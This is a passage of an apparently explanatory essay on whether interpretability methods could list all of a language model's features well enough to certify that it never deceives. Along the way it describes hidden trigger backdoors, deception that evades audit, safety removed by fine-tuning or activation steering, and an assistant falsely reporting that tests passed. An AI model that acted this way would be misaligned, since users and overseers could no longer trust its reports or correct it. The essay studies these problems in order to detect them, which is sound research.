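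Interference between listed features can have the same effect. With superposition, Elhage and colleagues write, the weights behind the reading of one feature look like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …) instead of (1, 0, 0, 0, …). If ε is 0.01, 51 other features that are fully present and leak in the positive direction add 0.51 to the reading, which is enough to activate F. Such a combination may never occur in ordinary text, but an attacker could construct it. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen changes to the input more than tripled as superposition formed. A complete inventory would include these small connections, and an auditor could add them up, but only if they didn't treat them as noise.

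### What counts as a deliberate failure

The universal claim has to be restricted to something like the "deliberate" failures that Olah mentioned. If a model tells a driver that a bridge is open when it closed an hour ago, the statement is false, but no feature or circuit in the model need be at fault. A complete inventory therefore could not certify that a model will never say anything false, though it might certify that the model will never lie.

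*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives one formal definition of intent. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were that action guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knows he will, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

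*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) builds on this kind of definition. One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about the proposition, and the deceiver doesn't hold that belief. The second condition concerns the other agent's mind, so an inventory of the model's features could at most show that the model tries to deceive.

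Misleading users as a side effect is a bigger problem. Suppose a coding assistant falsely writes "all tests passed" because that is the quickest way to finish the task. It would still write this if the user were going to believe the tests had passed anyway, so on the definition of Ward and colleagues it doesn't intend to mislead anyone. A certificate that excluded only intended deception would not rule out this behaviour, which most users would want to know about.

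The definition also depends on what the agent believes and wants, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that in current language models both are hard to establish. They distinguish behaviour that merely has a misleading effect from behaviour that an agent chooses because of what the other party will believe. An opossum that plays dead is reacting by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A language model that has learned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice is probably more like the opossum. They also found cases in which it was unclear whether a model was lying at all:

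- They took a scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, that casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but wrote it like a scene from a novel, with descriptions of its posture and voice. MASK would count this as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed in the situation.
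- They told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very difficult to get it to drop the claim. They think the prompt may really have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case the claim was a mistake and not a lie.

A complete inventory would help with some of this. Smith and colleagues have to infer a model's reasons by changing its situation and watching what it does, but an auditor with the inventory could look at which features cause the false statement. In the model with the Alice rule, the cause would be a feature for the user's name, while in a model that bluffs, the causes would include some representation of the listener's beliefs. An auditor might therefore define deliberate deception as a false statement that the model makes partly because of its representation of somebody's beliefs. The Alice model isn't deliberately deceptive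 under that definition, so hidden triggers would need a separate certificate.

A complete inventory might also miss some deceptive models. Smith and colleagues favour the view that a system has a belief if treating it as having that belief predicts its behaviour well, even if no internal representation corresponds to the belief. They give the extreme example of a model that is a huge table of stored answers. Some of the answers might count as strategic deception when judged from the outside, even though nothing inside the table distinguishes them from the others.

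They also consider a simpler target: any statement the model believes to be false. This avoids the question of motive, and it should include all strategic lies, since a strategic liar must be able to say what it believes to be untrue. But it would also raise alarms that don't matter, and fiction and shifting beliefs would still cause trouble. The worked example avoids the word "deliberate". Its certificate lists permitted and forbidden connections, and people can argue about whether the right connections are forbidden without first agreeing on what an intention is.

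### Misuse and honest mistakes

Even a perfect certificate against deliberate deception would not rule out several kinds of harm. One is misuse, in which the model complies with a user who wants something harmful. Jones and colleagues tested whether models would give out instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A model needs only knowledge of chemistry and a tendency to be helpful to do this.

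Auditors could try to certify that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, or that this knowledge never reaches its answers. But a safety officer and a poisoner may need some of the same facts, and the text the model receives often doesn't show which of them is asking. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest learning from the US armed forces, which test a dangerous weapon and also require the people who operate it to qualify first.

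A complete inventory would also not rule out honest mistakes. A model that learned a wrong dose from a bad source will repeat it with no intent to deceive. Ordinary testing is better suited to such errors, because the model doesn't try to hide them. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about flattery, which developers can measure in a model's behaviour and reduce with further training. Looking inside the model would add most in the case of a strategic deceiver, which might adapt to the tests. Honest but very rare mistakes remain a problem for both approaches.

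### Plans held outside the network

An inventory lists what is inside the network, but an AI agent can keep part of its thinking elsewhere. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* gives the example of a system that follows recipes from a book. An auditor who examined only the system would find circuits for reading and following instructions, but not the recipes. Similarly, an agent on a long task might keep a file of notes and carry out one item each time it runs. A harmful plan could be spread over fifty items, each of which looks harmless to the model that executes it.

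A universal claim covers some of this, because the notes reach the model as an input and the claim holds for all inputs. If the auditor has proved that F can be active only when D exceeds 0.5, no document can change that. The claim doesn't cover harm that can occur without a forbidden connection at any step.

A deceptive model may also have no plan yet, since, as Hubinger pointed out, it need not think about deception in advance. When an opportunity arises, it could work out that nobody is watching. Its inventory would contain general circuits for reasoning and pursuing goals, which a useful model also needs. The certificate still holds if an auditor can tell from those circuits what the model would conclude in every situation, including ones that have never come up. Premise 4 assumes an auditor can do this, which is a lot to assume.

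### Changes after the audit

A certificate applies to one particular set of weights. Companies often adapt a model by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples), and Christodorescu and colleagues warn that this can weaken its safety training. In the worked example, fine-tuning would only have to change the bias from −1.5 to −0.9. F would then be active when C is 1 and D is 0, and the model could lie outside fiction.

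A model can be made unsafe without changing its weights. Angell and colleagues made unsafe versions of their models by adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations while the models ran, a technique called activation steering. In the example, this amounts to choosing u. They did it to estimate rare risks more efficiently, but anyone running an open model on their own computer could do it for other reasons.

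After fine-tuning, an auditor could quickly recheck the connections already on the list, since in the example this takes one line of arithmetic. But fine-tuning may also create new features, and to rule those out the auditor would have to establish again that the list is complete.

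## Whether a model consists of features that can be listed

The first premise of the argument is that a model's computation consists of features and the connections between them, and that researchers could list them all. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 that the evidence supports only a weaker claim, and that researchers often move from it to the stronger one without noticing.

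### The weak and the strong claim

The hypothesis that networks represent features as directions in activation space has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, many of the things a network represents are directions. In the strong version, all of them are, and the network's whole computation consists of combining them. Smith thinks the evidence for the weak version is good. Finding more directions, however many, doesn't establish the strong version, because the network may also do things that don't consist of combining directions.

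Smith also identified a separate assumption, that each direction has one meaning that a person can understand without studying the rest of the network. This could be false even if the strong claim were true, since a network might compute entirely with directions that mean nothing to people. The strong claim and this assumption together make up the strong feature hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, a large enough catalogue of interpretable features would completely describe the model's computation.

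The weak claim is enough for a researcher who wants to find a particular feature. An auditor who certifies that a mechanism is absent also has to know that the catalogue covers everything the model does. Smith doubted that many researchers would defend the strong hypothesis if someone spelled it out, but thought that the plan of going through all the features depends on it anyway.

### Six entries or nine

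One of Smith's objections is that different lists of features can describe the same activations. Suppose a network represents an object's colour with three directions (red, blue, green) and its shape with three more (circle, triangle, square). A dictionary could have six entries, one for each direction, so that a blue square activates two of them, or nine entries, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. Both dictionaries describe the activations exactly.

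A sparse autoencoder with enough entries will tend to learn the nine colour-shape combinations instead of the six separate colours and shapes, because its training penalty is proportional to the sum of the strengths it uses. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular arrows of length 1, the six-entry dictionary represents a blue square with a strength of 1 for each, which adds up to 2. The nine-entry dictionary has one arrow of length 1 pointing halfway between them, and needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reproduce the activation perfectly, so the reconstruction error can't show which list matches the parts that the network uses.

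The choice of list matters for an absence certificate. The nine-entry list has no entry for "blue", and the six-entry list has none for "blue square", although the network can represent both. If only blue squares are dangerous, an auditor with the six-entry list would find no match. A disconnection certificate is less vulnerable to this problem if the auditor works out what the circuit does with every combination of colour and shape.

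A dictionary can keep growing in this way until it has one entry for every text in the training data. Smith compared the result to Jorge Luis Borges's story "Funes the Memorious", about a man with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name. He can list as many numbers as he likes, but their names don't show how they relate to each other. Smith also doubted that the world divides into simple concepts, since "dog" might be one concept or a compound of all the breeds.

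### Values that match nothing in the text

Labelling a direction by the texts that activate it most works if the direction stands for something in those texts. But a computer program that repeats a step ten times keeps a count of the repetitions, and the count may not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. Smith thought a network could contain similar variables, and that they would be hard to interpret without understanding the procedure that uses them.

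Researchers have since found an intermediate value of roughly this kind. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, and that later layers convert 14 to February. To check this, they copied the part of the activations that carries the result from a month question into an unrelated addition problem. The model then gave the predicted sum, or the sum plus 100 (a quirk they could only partly explain), in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month.

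This result is evidence against reading every feature from the text alone, but not against listing features, because the sum was explicit enough for researchers to find it, move it and predict the effect.

### Knowledge without an entry

Knowledge that a system has without representing it anywhere is a harder case for the premise. Smith took this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. A chess program might always move its knights correctly without containing a statement of the rule, because many small parts of the program together produce legal moves. Dennett argued that some knowledge must be tacit, because if a system needed a representation of every rule it follows, it would also need a rule for using that representation, and so on forever.

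Smith's example was AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations before it moves. If it prefers one move to another because the first did better in a search 200 moves deep, the reason isn't stored in any one place. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search like this in a language model, and used the example only to show that tacit computation exists. Bacteria, a more ordinary example, pursue reproductive success effectively without representing it as a goal. A model might similarly behave as though it had a goal, even if an auditor looked for a "goal" feature and found none.

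Proponents can reply that the inventory includes connections as well as features, so if a rule is spread over a hundred small circuits, all hundred are on the list. This fairly answers the charge that the list would be incomplete, but the auditor then has to work out what the hundred circuits do together, which is harder than finding one entry and checking its label. The fourth premise concerns this step. When knowledge is tacit, a list of features alone therefore can't certify that a model is safe, and a certificate based on circuits is much harder to obtain. Nobody knows whether language models hold goals or deceptive plans spread over many circuits in this way.

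### What should count as a feature

Whether a list of features could be complete depends on what a feature is. The three definitions that Elhage and colleagues considered in 2022 would produce very different inventories:

| Definition | What goes on the list | Problem for an inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Any function of the input | "Blue", "square", "blue square", "cat or car" and so on without end | Nobody could finish the list, and most entries would be arbitrary mixtures |
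| A property that people can understand | Only what somebody recognises | The list is readable by definition, but omits whatever people don't understand |
| A property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron | Whatever would get its own neuron in a larger model | The test refers to a network that nobody has built, and not to the one under audit |

Elhage and colleagues rejected the first definition because "cat" and "car" seem to be features but "cat plus car" does not. They rejected the second because a protein-folding network might use a chemical structure that no chemist has described. They preferred the third, though they admitted it was slightly circular.

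The second definition is the most dangerous for an auditor because it guarantees premise 3 (that an auditor can read every entry) but makes premise 1 false for any network that uses concepts people lack. The third would give the auditor an objective list if large networks did settle on the same neurons. But it assumes that the world divides into definite properties, which Smith disputes, and it offers no procedure for checking a particular model.

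### Features with several dimensions

A single direction can represent only how strongly something is present. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked whether some features need more than one dimension. They call such a feature "irreducible" if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into independent features or into features that never occur together. For example, a place's latitude and longitude are two separate features if they vary independently, and a set of numbers, one for each breed of dog, is many separate features if only one is ever active at a time.

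"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" describes a search for features that cannot be broken down into separate one-dimensional ones. The method groups the entries of sparse autoencoders into clusters with similar directions and examines the activations that each cluster reconstructs. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, it revealed circles on which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lie in order. These three clusters ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a measure of how hard a feature is to break down.

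A simplified version of the weekday circle shows why two separate entries, one for each coordinate, would describe it poorly. If Monday is at (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1 and the other days follow anticlockwise at equal distances, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, and neither coordinate means anything by itself.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, two open models, 49 questions such as "two days from Monday" and 144 similar ones about months. Mistral answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the activation for the day or month to a different point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average value. In early layers, this had almost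 as much effect on the answer as replacing the whole layer. GPT-2 has the circles too but got only 8 day questions and 10 month questions right, so a model can have a representation without being able to use it for a task.

These circles refute the claim that every feature is a single direction, but not the premise that a model's features can be listed, because an inventory could include the weekday circle as one entry with two coordinates. Engels and colleagues found few other features of this kind that they could interpret, and didn't know whether that was because few exist.

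Olah replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), conceding that the 2022 paper had treated two claims as one, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. By linearity he means that a network combines features by adding them, and that scaling a feature changes its intensity but not its meaning. He considers linearity much more important, because without it researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret weights. If some features have several dimensions, most of their work can continue with little change.

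On this view, each point on the weekday circle defines a ray from the centre with a fixed meaning, and the circle is a continuous collection of such rays. There are infinitely many rays, but an auditor could still make a claim about all of them without listing them. Suppose the circle has radius 1 with Monday at (1, 0), and a neuron multiplies the first coordinate by 1, ignores the second, and has a bias of −0.5. The neuron is active exactly where the first coordinate exceeds 0.5, which is everywhere within 60° of Monday. That includes Sunday and Tuesday, which are 51° away, and excludes the other four days.

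### Whether the weekday circle is continuous

Olah suggested testing whether such a circle is really one feature by checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues had found something similar in Mistral, where "very early" on a day moved the activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next.

Later experiments make this look like a coincidence of geometry. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of about the same size. The researchers then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day, which changed the predicted hour by less than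 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but not on the circle.

When an activation was moved around the weekday circle at a constant speed in an early layer, the model's later activations and output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. The circle therefore seems to consist of seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring.

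This helps the premise a little, since seven states are easier to list than a continuum. But Gupta and colleagues studied a single concept, which has only seven values. Quantities that vary smoothly may be different. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text along a curve (a "manifold"), which a family of dictionary entries divides into sections.

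The weekday and month circles are also a poor guide to how a model calculates. Feucht and colleagues found the circle at the word "August", where the model reads the month, but not at the place in the middle layers where it adds the two numbers. There the model uses a general mechanism for addition, which includes 28 neurons that it also uses for hours, weekdays and plain sums. This is consistent with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, which show that the circle carries information about the month. An auditor who found a circle of months in the inventory might reasonably but wrongly have guessed that the model adds by moving around it.

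### Dictionaries of different sizes

If a model has one true list of features, larger dictionaries should recover more of it without changing what smaller ones found. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They called a set of units "canonical" if it was unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be divided further).

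Researchers trained eight sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 entries, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. An entry that improved the reconstruction had added something new, while one that made it worse duplicated something the smaller dictionary already had. To sort entries in bulk, they used the cosine similarity between entries' directions, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size, including an entry for the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary had therefore missed some features, which bears on the second premise.

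Other entries in the larger dictionaries resembled several entries in a smaller one, much as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". To break these down, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the first one's dictionary, so that it described each entry as a combination of simpler ones. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, Germany, electricity, astronomy and words that begin with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 entries, a language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

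The second autoencoder's breakdown accounted for only 55% of the variation among the entries. It also does not show that the network represents Einstein by combining these parts, because the second autoencoder was not given the network's activations or weights. Still, the parts it found closely resembled the entries of small dictionaries trained directly on GPT-2, which supports Smith's conjecture that larger dictionaries fill up with compounds.

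This result weakens the version of the premise that researchers had hoped to establish by training ever larger dictionaries. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advised researchers to choose a size that suits the task. That advice is reasonable for finding a particular feature, but an auditor who has to certify that a model contains no harmful mechanism would need some reason to think that any such mechanism would be visible at the chosen size.

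### Dictionaries from different starting points

An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers, which are determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders that differed only in their seed. Each had 32,768 entries and was trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose then paired the entries of one autoencoder with those of the other so that the total similarity was as high as possible. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both for what the entries detect and for what they add to the reconstruction.

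By this standard the two dictionaries shared 42% of their entries. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 entries, the figure was 30%. Even when nine dictionaries were trained from different seeds, about 35% of the entries in an average one appeared in none of the others. Many of these entries had good descriptions, so they weren't just noise. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. It was also higher for older autoencoders, which use a sparsity penalty, than for top-k autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, not an exhaustive list of the features that a model "truly" uses.

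A larger study is less discouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that an entry in one dictionary reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the others, though their matching rule was more lenient. Most entries reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few fell in between. Removing unstable entries damaged the reconstruction far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

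They also found that the unstable entries together occupy much the same region of activation space in every dictionary, but each dictionary divides the region up differently. For example, three arrows 120° apart in a plane inside activation space can together reach every point of the plane, and since strengths can't be negative, no fewer than three could. If all three are turned by 60°, the new arrows also reach every point, but each is 60° from the nearest old arrow, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so a comparison would find nothing in common between the two dictionaries. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give a similar explanation for features that lie on curves and surfaces. Their experiments suggest that autoencoders tend to break such shapes into overlapping fragments, and they propose treating the whole shape as the unit.

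If this is right, the variation between seeds changes the unit to be listed but does not refute the premise. Auditors would list regions or shapes that every dictionary agrees on, but a region with many dimensions and no natural axes is harder to interpret than a single direction. Unstable entries matter little on average, but that is not very reassuring, because they were active on only 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and a universal claim must also hold in rare cases.

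### Listing parts of the weights

All these methods divide up activations, but a network computes with its weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that activation-based methods replace a network's layers with simpler functions of a different form, which makes it hard to connect their descriptions to the network's weights. They add that this makes it difficult to predict how the network will behave on inputs unlike those researchers studied. Those inputs matter most for enumerative safety.

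Their alternative is to split the weights themselves. A layer's weights form a table of numbers, and they write each table as a sum of simple tables. Each simple table reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. The method builds on earlier work such as *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four requirements that such a split has to meet:

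1. The parts add up to the original weights.
2. On any input, researchers can remove the inactive parts in any combination without changing the output.
3. Each part is as simple as possible.
4. Each input needs as few parts as possible.

The first requirement alone barely narrows the choice of split, because a table of weights can be divided in many ways, as *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out. For example, a layer that passes two numbers, a and b, through unchanged can be split into a part that passes on a and a part that passes on b. It can also be split into a part that outputs (a + b)/2 in both places and a part that outputs (a − b)/2 in the first place and its negative in the second. Both splits add up to (a, b). But if a and b are seldom present together, the first split usually needs only one part while the second needs both, so the fourth requirement favours the first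 split.

The second requirement is meant to stop a dictionary from listing one real part as many entries. Suppose a method replaced one real part with fifty narrow copies, each marked as active on a different kind of text. If researchers may leave any of the inactive copies switched on, then on some inputs several copies will act at once and spoil the output. Bushnaq and colleagues enforce the requirement with an adversary, a procedure that searches during training for the combination of removals that most damages the output.

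They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available parts were used, with an average of 205 per token. When they repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many parts available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count), while the activation-based dictionaries they tested grew with the space available. This is the best evidence so far that a network can have a definite number of parts, and it answers the worry about dictionary size, at least for one small model. It also changes the unit again, from something the model represents to something the model does.

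The decomposition only partly passes a test of the second requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much the model's predictions changed when an adversary chose which inactive parts to remove. On a scale where 0 means no change, the predictions changed by 0.8 after the adversary had searched for 20 steps and by 25 after 160. The researchers describe the decomposition as "clearly not at all robust" at that point, although they argue that complete robustness would not be desirable. Some parts seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative, so the assumption that each part has one meaning can fail here too.

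*Weights Read and Write Features* says that existing methods of this kind are difficult to apply to large models, and proposes using activations to guide the choice of parts. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms* also saves computing power, by looking only for the parts that process a chosen set of texts. Those parts may be enough to explain a known behaviour, but an auditor trying to rule out a mechanism would also need the parts that those texts never use.

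## Whether the list can be known to be complete

Even if researchers agreed on whether to list directions, regions or parts of the weights, the second premise would also require their list to contain every such unit in the model, and an auditor would need good reason to believe that it does. If an auditor read ten million entries and found no harmful mechanism, there could still be one in a unit missing from the list.

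### What the largest dictionaries left out

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI built dictionaries of millions of features for commercial models. Anthropic researchers trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet (*Scaling Monosemanticity*). Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained one on GPT-4, using activations for 40 billion tokens from a single layer near the end of the network (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*).

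| Model | Entries | Unused | Entries in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

Both teams counted an entry as unused if it was never active in 10 million tokens, but some of these entries may detect very rare things. An entry that responds correctly to something found once in 100 million tokens would have a 90% chance of never being active in a sample of that size.

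Researchers usually measure reconstruction by the share of variance explained. This is 1 minus the ratio of the error's average squared length to the activations' average squared distance from their mean. The Claude dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 entries active on an average token. At exactly 65%, the error is typically about 59% (the square root of 0.35) as long as the part of the activation that the dictionary is supposed to explain.

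Gao and colleagues also replaced GPT-4's own activations with the dictionary's version and measured how well the model then predicted text. Its predictions worsened by only 1.8% as much as when the activations were replaced with zeros, but that is a lenient comparison, because zeros ruin a model completely. With the dictionary in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing power. Much of what separates GPT-4 from a considerably weaker model was therefore missing from the dictionary or distorted by it.

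To find out which concepts had their own entries, the Anthropic researchers needed topics that already had a full list. They gave Claude a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five entries most active on its last token. Claude then described what each entry responds to, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions singled out the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet can name all the London boroughs, and dozens of streets in many of them, but in the largest dictionary the researchers found entries for only about 60% of the boroughs. They could check this because the boroughs are public knowledge, whereas nobody has a list of Claude's mechanisms to compare a dictionary with.

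The reconstruction can include a concept that has no entry of its own. The researchers point out that entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. An auditor wouldn't find a dangerous concept represented this way by searching the labels, but might find it by working out what combinations of entries do.

### Common concepts come first

The researchers then looked for entries for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Whether a concept had an entry depended mostly on how often its name occurs in the training text. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having an entry when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of entries in use. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule,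 a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion entries in use, some 80 times as many as the largest dictionary has.

The number of entries is a poor measure of coverage because some entries in a larger dictionary split up a single entry from a smaller one. The smallest Claude dictionary had one San Francisco entry, the next had two and the largest had eleven. Other entries, such as a group about earthquakes, had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

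The researchers did not estimate the total number of features and wrote that they didn't know how they would tell if they had found them all. They thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short, even for the one layer they studied. Finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training Claude took. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) said that fully mapping a leading model might require billions or trillions of features.

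Olah made a rough estimate in an Anthropic research update that July. The largest dictionary had entries for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude's knowledge also covered small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah supposed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary contained, or more than a billion. He called the missing features "dark matter", after the matter that astronomers can detect only by its effects. They might be the vast majority of a network's features, and finding any rarer than some limit might be effectively impossible without much more efficient methods.

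The estimate assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature. If Claude represents an intersection by combining features for two streets, it needs far fewer features than there are intersections. Combination is less likely to help with another kind of feature Olah mentioned, which serves only to recall a particular memorised passage. Such features could be both numerous and extremely rare.

### What the reconstruction error contains

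Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used Olah's phrase in a slightly different sense, to mean whatever a dictionary fails to reconstruct. They took published dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models and tried to predict the reconstruction error on each token using only weighted sums of the numbers in the original activation. They could predict about half of the error, although the share varied between 15% and 72% across dictionaries. Random noise would not be predictable. Engels and colleagues concluded that the dictionaries were mostly failing to learn whole regions of activation space, which may contain ordinary features that a larger dictionary would pick up.

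The unpredictable half seems to be different. As dictionaries grew, its size in the middle layers stayed about the same, provided the number of active entries did too. A new autoencoder trained on this half alone reconstructed it poorly and had entries that were harder to interpret. This half is probably not harmless noise, because leaving it out made the model's predictions worse in proportion to its size.

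Gao and colleagues had already noticed that the error on GPT-4 seemed to level off above zero. According to the formula they fitted, a dictionary of 16 million entries with 128 active would leave about 23% of the variance unexplained, and 18 points of that would remain however large the dictionary became. A dictionary a thousand times larger would still leave 19%, if the formula holds so far beyond the sizes they trained. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations may contain noise, or structure of another kind, but the size of the error doesn't show which. A complete list of features could leave out noise, but if the unexplained part is computation that doesn't consist of features, the first premise is false.

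The figures reported for newer dictionaries are much higher, but some are misleading. In many language models a few activation values are enormous, largely regardless of the text, so the activations vary mainly along one direction. A dictionary that reproduces this direction explains nearly all the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, that explained 99.96% of the variance. All the other directions together held only about 0.11% of the variance, and the dictionaries failed to explain a third of that.

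Across the models tested, the unexplained share of variance outside the dominant direction was between 12% and 33%. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut this share to about 22% for Qwen, but reduced the other models' error by less than 5%. The dictionaries were small and trained on five million tokens, so these results don't establish the best achievable performance, but they show that an auditor should ask which variance a dictionary explains.

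Delisle and Tan found a milder version of the problem in Gemma Scope 2, where the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was about twice the overall figure. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025) trained these dictionaries on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter model. Google DeepMind (2025) advertised the collection as "full coverage at scale", which describes the range of models and layers, not the share of features found. The collection does cover far more of each model than the single layers that Anthropic and OpenAI studied in 2024.

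### The chance of never seeing a feature

A dictionary can only learn a feature that is active somewhere in its training data. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction *f* of tokens. The chance that it is inactive on any one token is 1 − *f*, so the chance that it is inactive on all of *N* independently drawn tokens is:

(1 − f)^N ≈ e^(−fN)

The table gives this chance for a sample of a billion tokens and for the 40 billion that Gao and colleagues used.

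| The feature is active once in | Never seen in 1 billion tokens | Never seen in 40 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens | 0.005% | almost never |
| 1 billion | 37% | almost never |
| 10 billion | 90% | 2% |
| 100 billion | 99% | 67% |
| 1 trillion | 99.9% | 96% |

Very rare features could still matter in use. In a model that processes a trillion tokens a day, a feature that activates on one token in ten billion would activate about a hundred times a day.

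The table is also too optimistic in two ways. First, an autoencoder probably needs many examples of a feature before it learns an entry for it. If it needed a thousand, learning a one-in-a-billion feature would take about a trillion tokens. The Anthropic researchers likewise expected the data required to grow in proportion to the number of features. Second, tokens are not independent. A feature for a minor character in a novel might be active 500 times in that book and nowhere else, so the sample contains either hundreds of examples or none, and the chance of missing the feature depends on the number of books sampled.

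### Text that the auditors did not use

The fraction *f* also depends on the text. A model might behave normally until a prompt contains a code word that somebody slipped into its training data. The code word never occurs on ordinary web pages, so the feature that detects it has an *f* of zero there, and no amount of web text will reveal it. Segerie objected in his 2023 essay that a dictionary need not contain the features behind a hidden behaviour if the dictionary's training data never trigger that behaviour.

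If auditors build the inventory from sampled activations, the list can only be complete for the kinds of input they sampled. This undermines one of the main attractions of an inventory, which is that its assurance of safety should not depend on which text the auditors used.

Published dictionaries have had gaps of this sort. The data used to build the Claude dictionaries contained no images and no conversations in the format that Claude uses with its users. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, built dictionaries for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, but used only educational web pages. They also measured reconstruction on pages from the same collection, so their test couldn't detect a feature that is active only in conversations.

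Dictionaries work to some extent beyond their training data. The Claude dictionary's entry for the Golden Gate Bridge is also active on pictures of the bridge, and several entries are active on the conversation format, which the training data lacked. He and colleagues found entries that make Qwen3 refuse requests. These results are encouraging for reading the entries a dictionary already has, but they don't show that it has an entry for everything that occurs only in other data.

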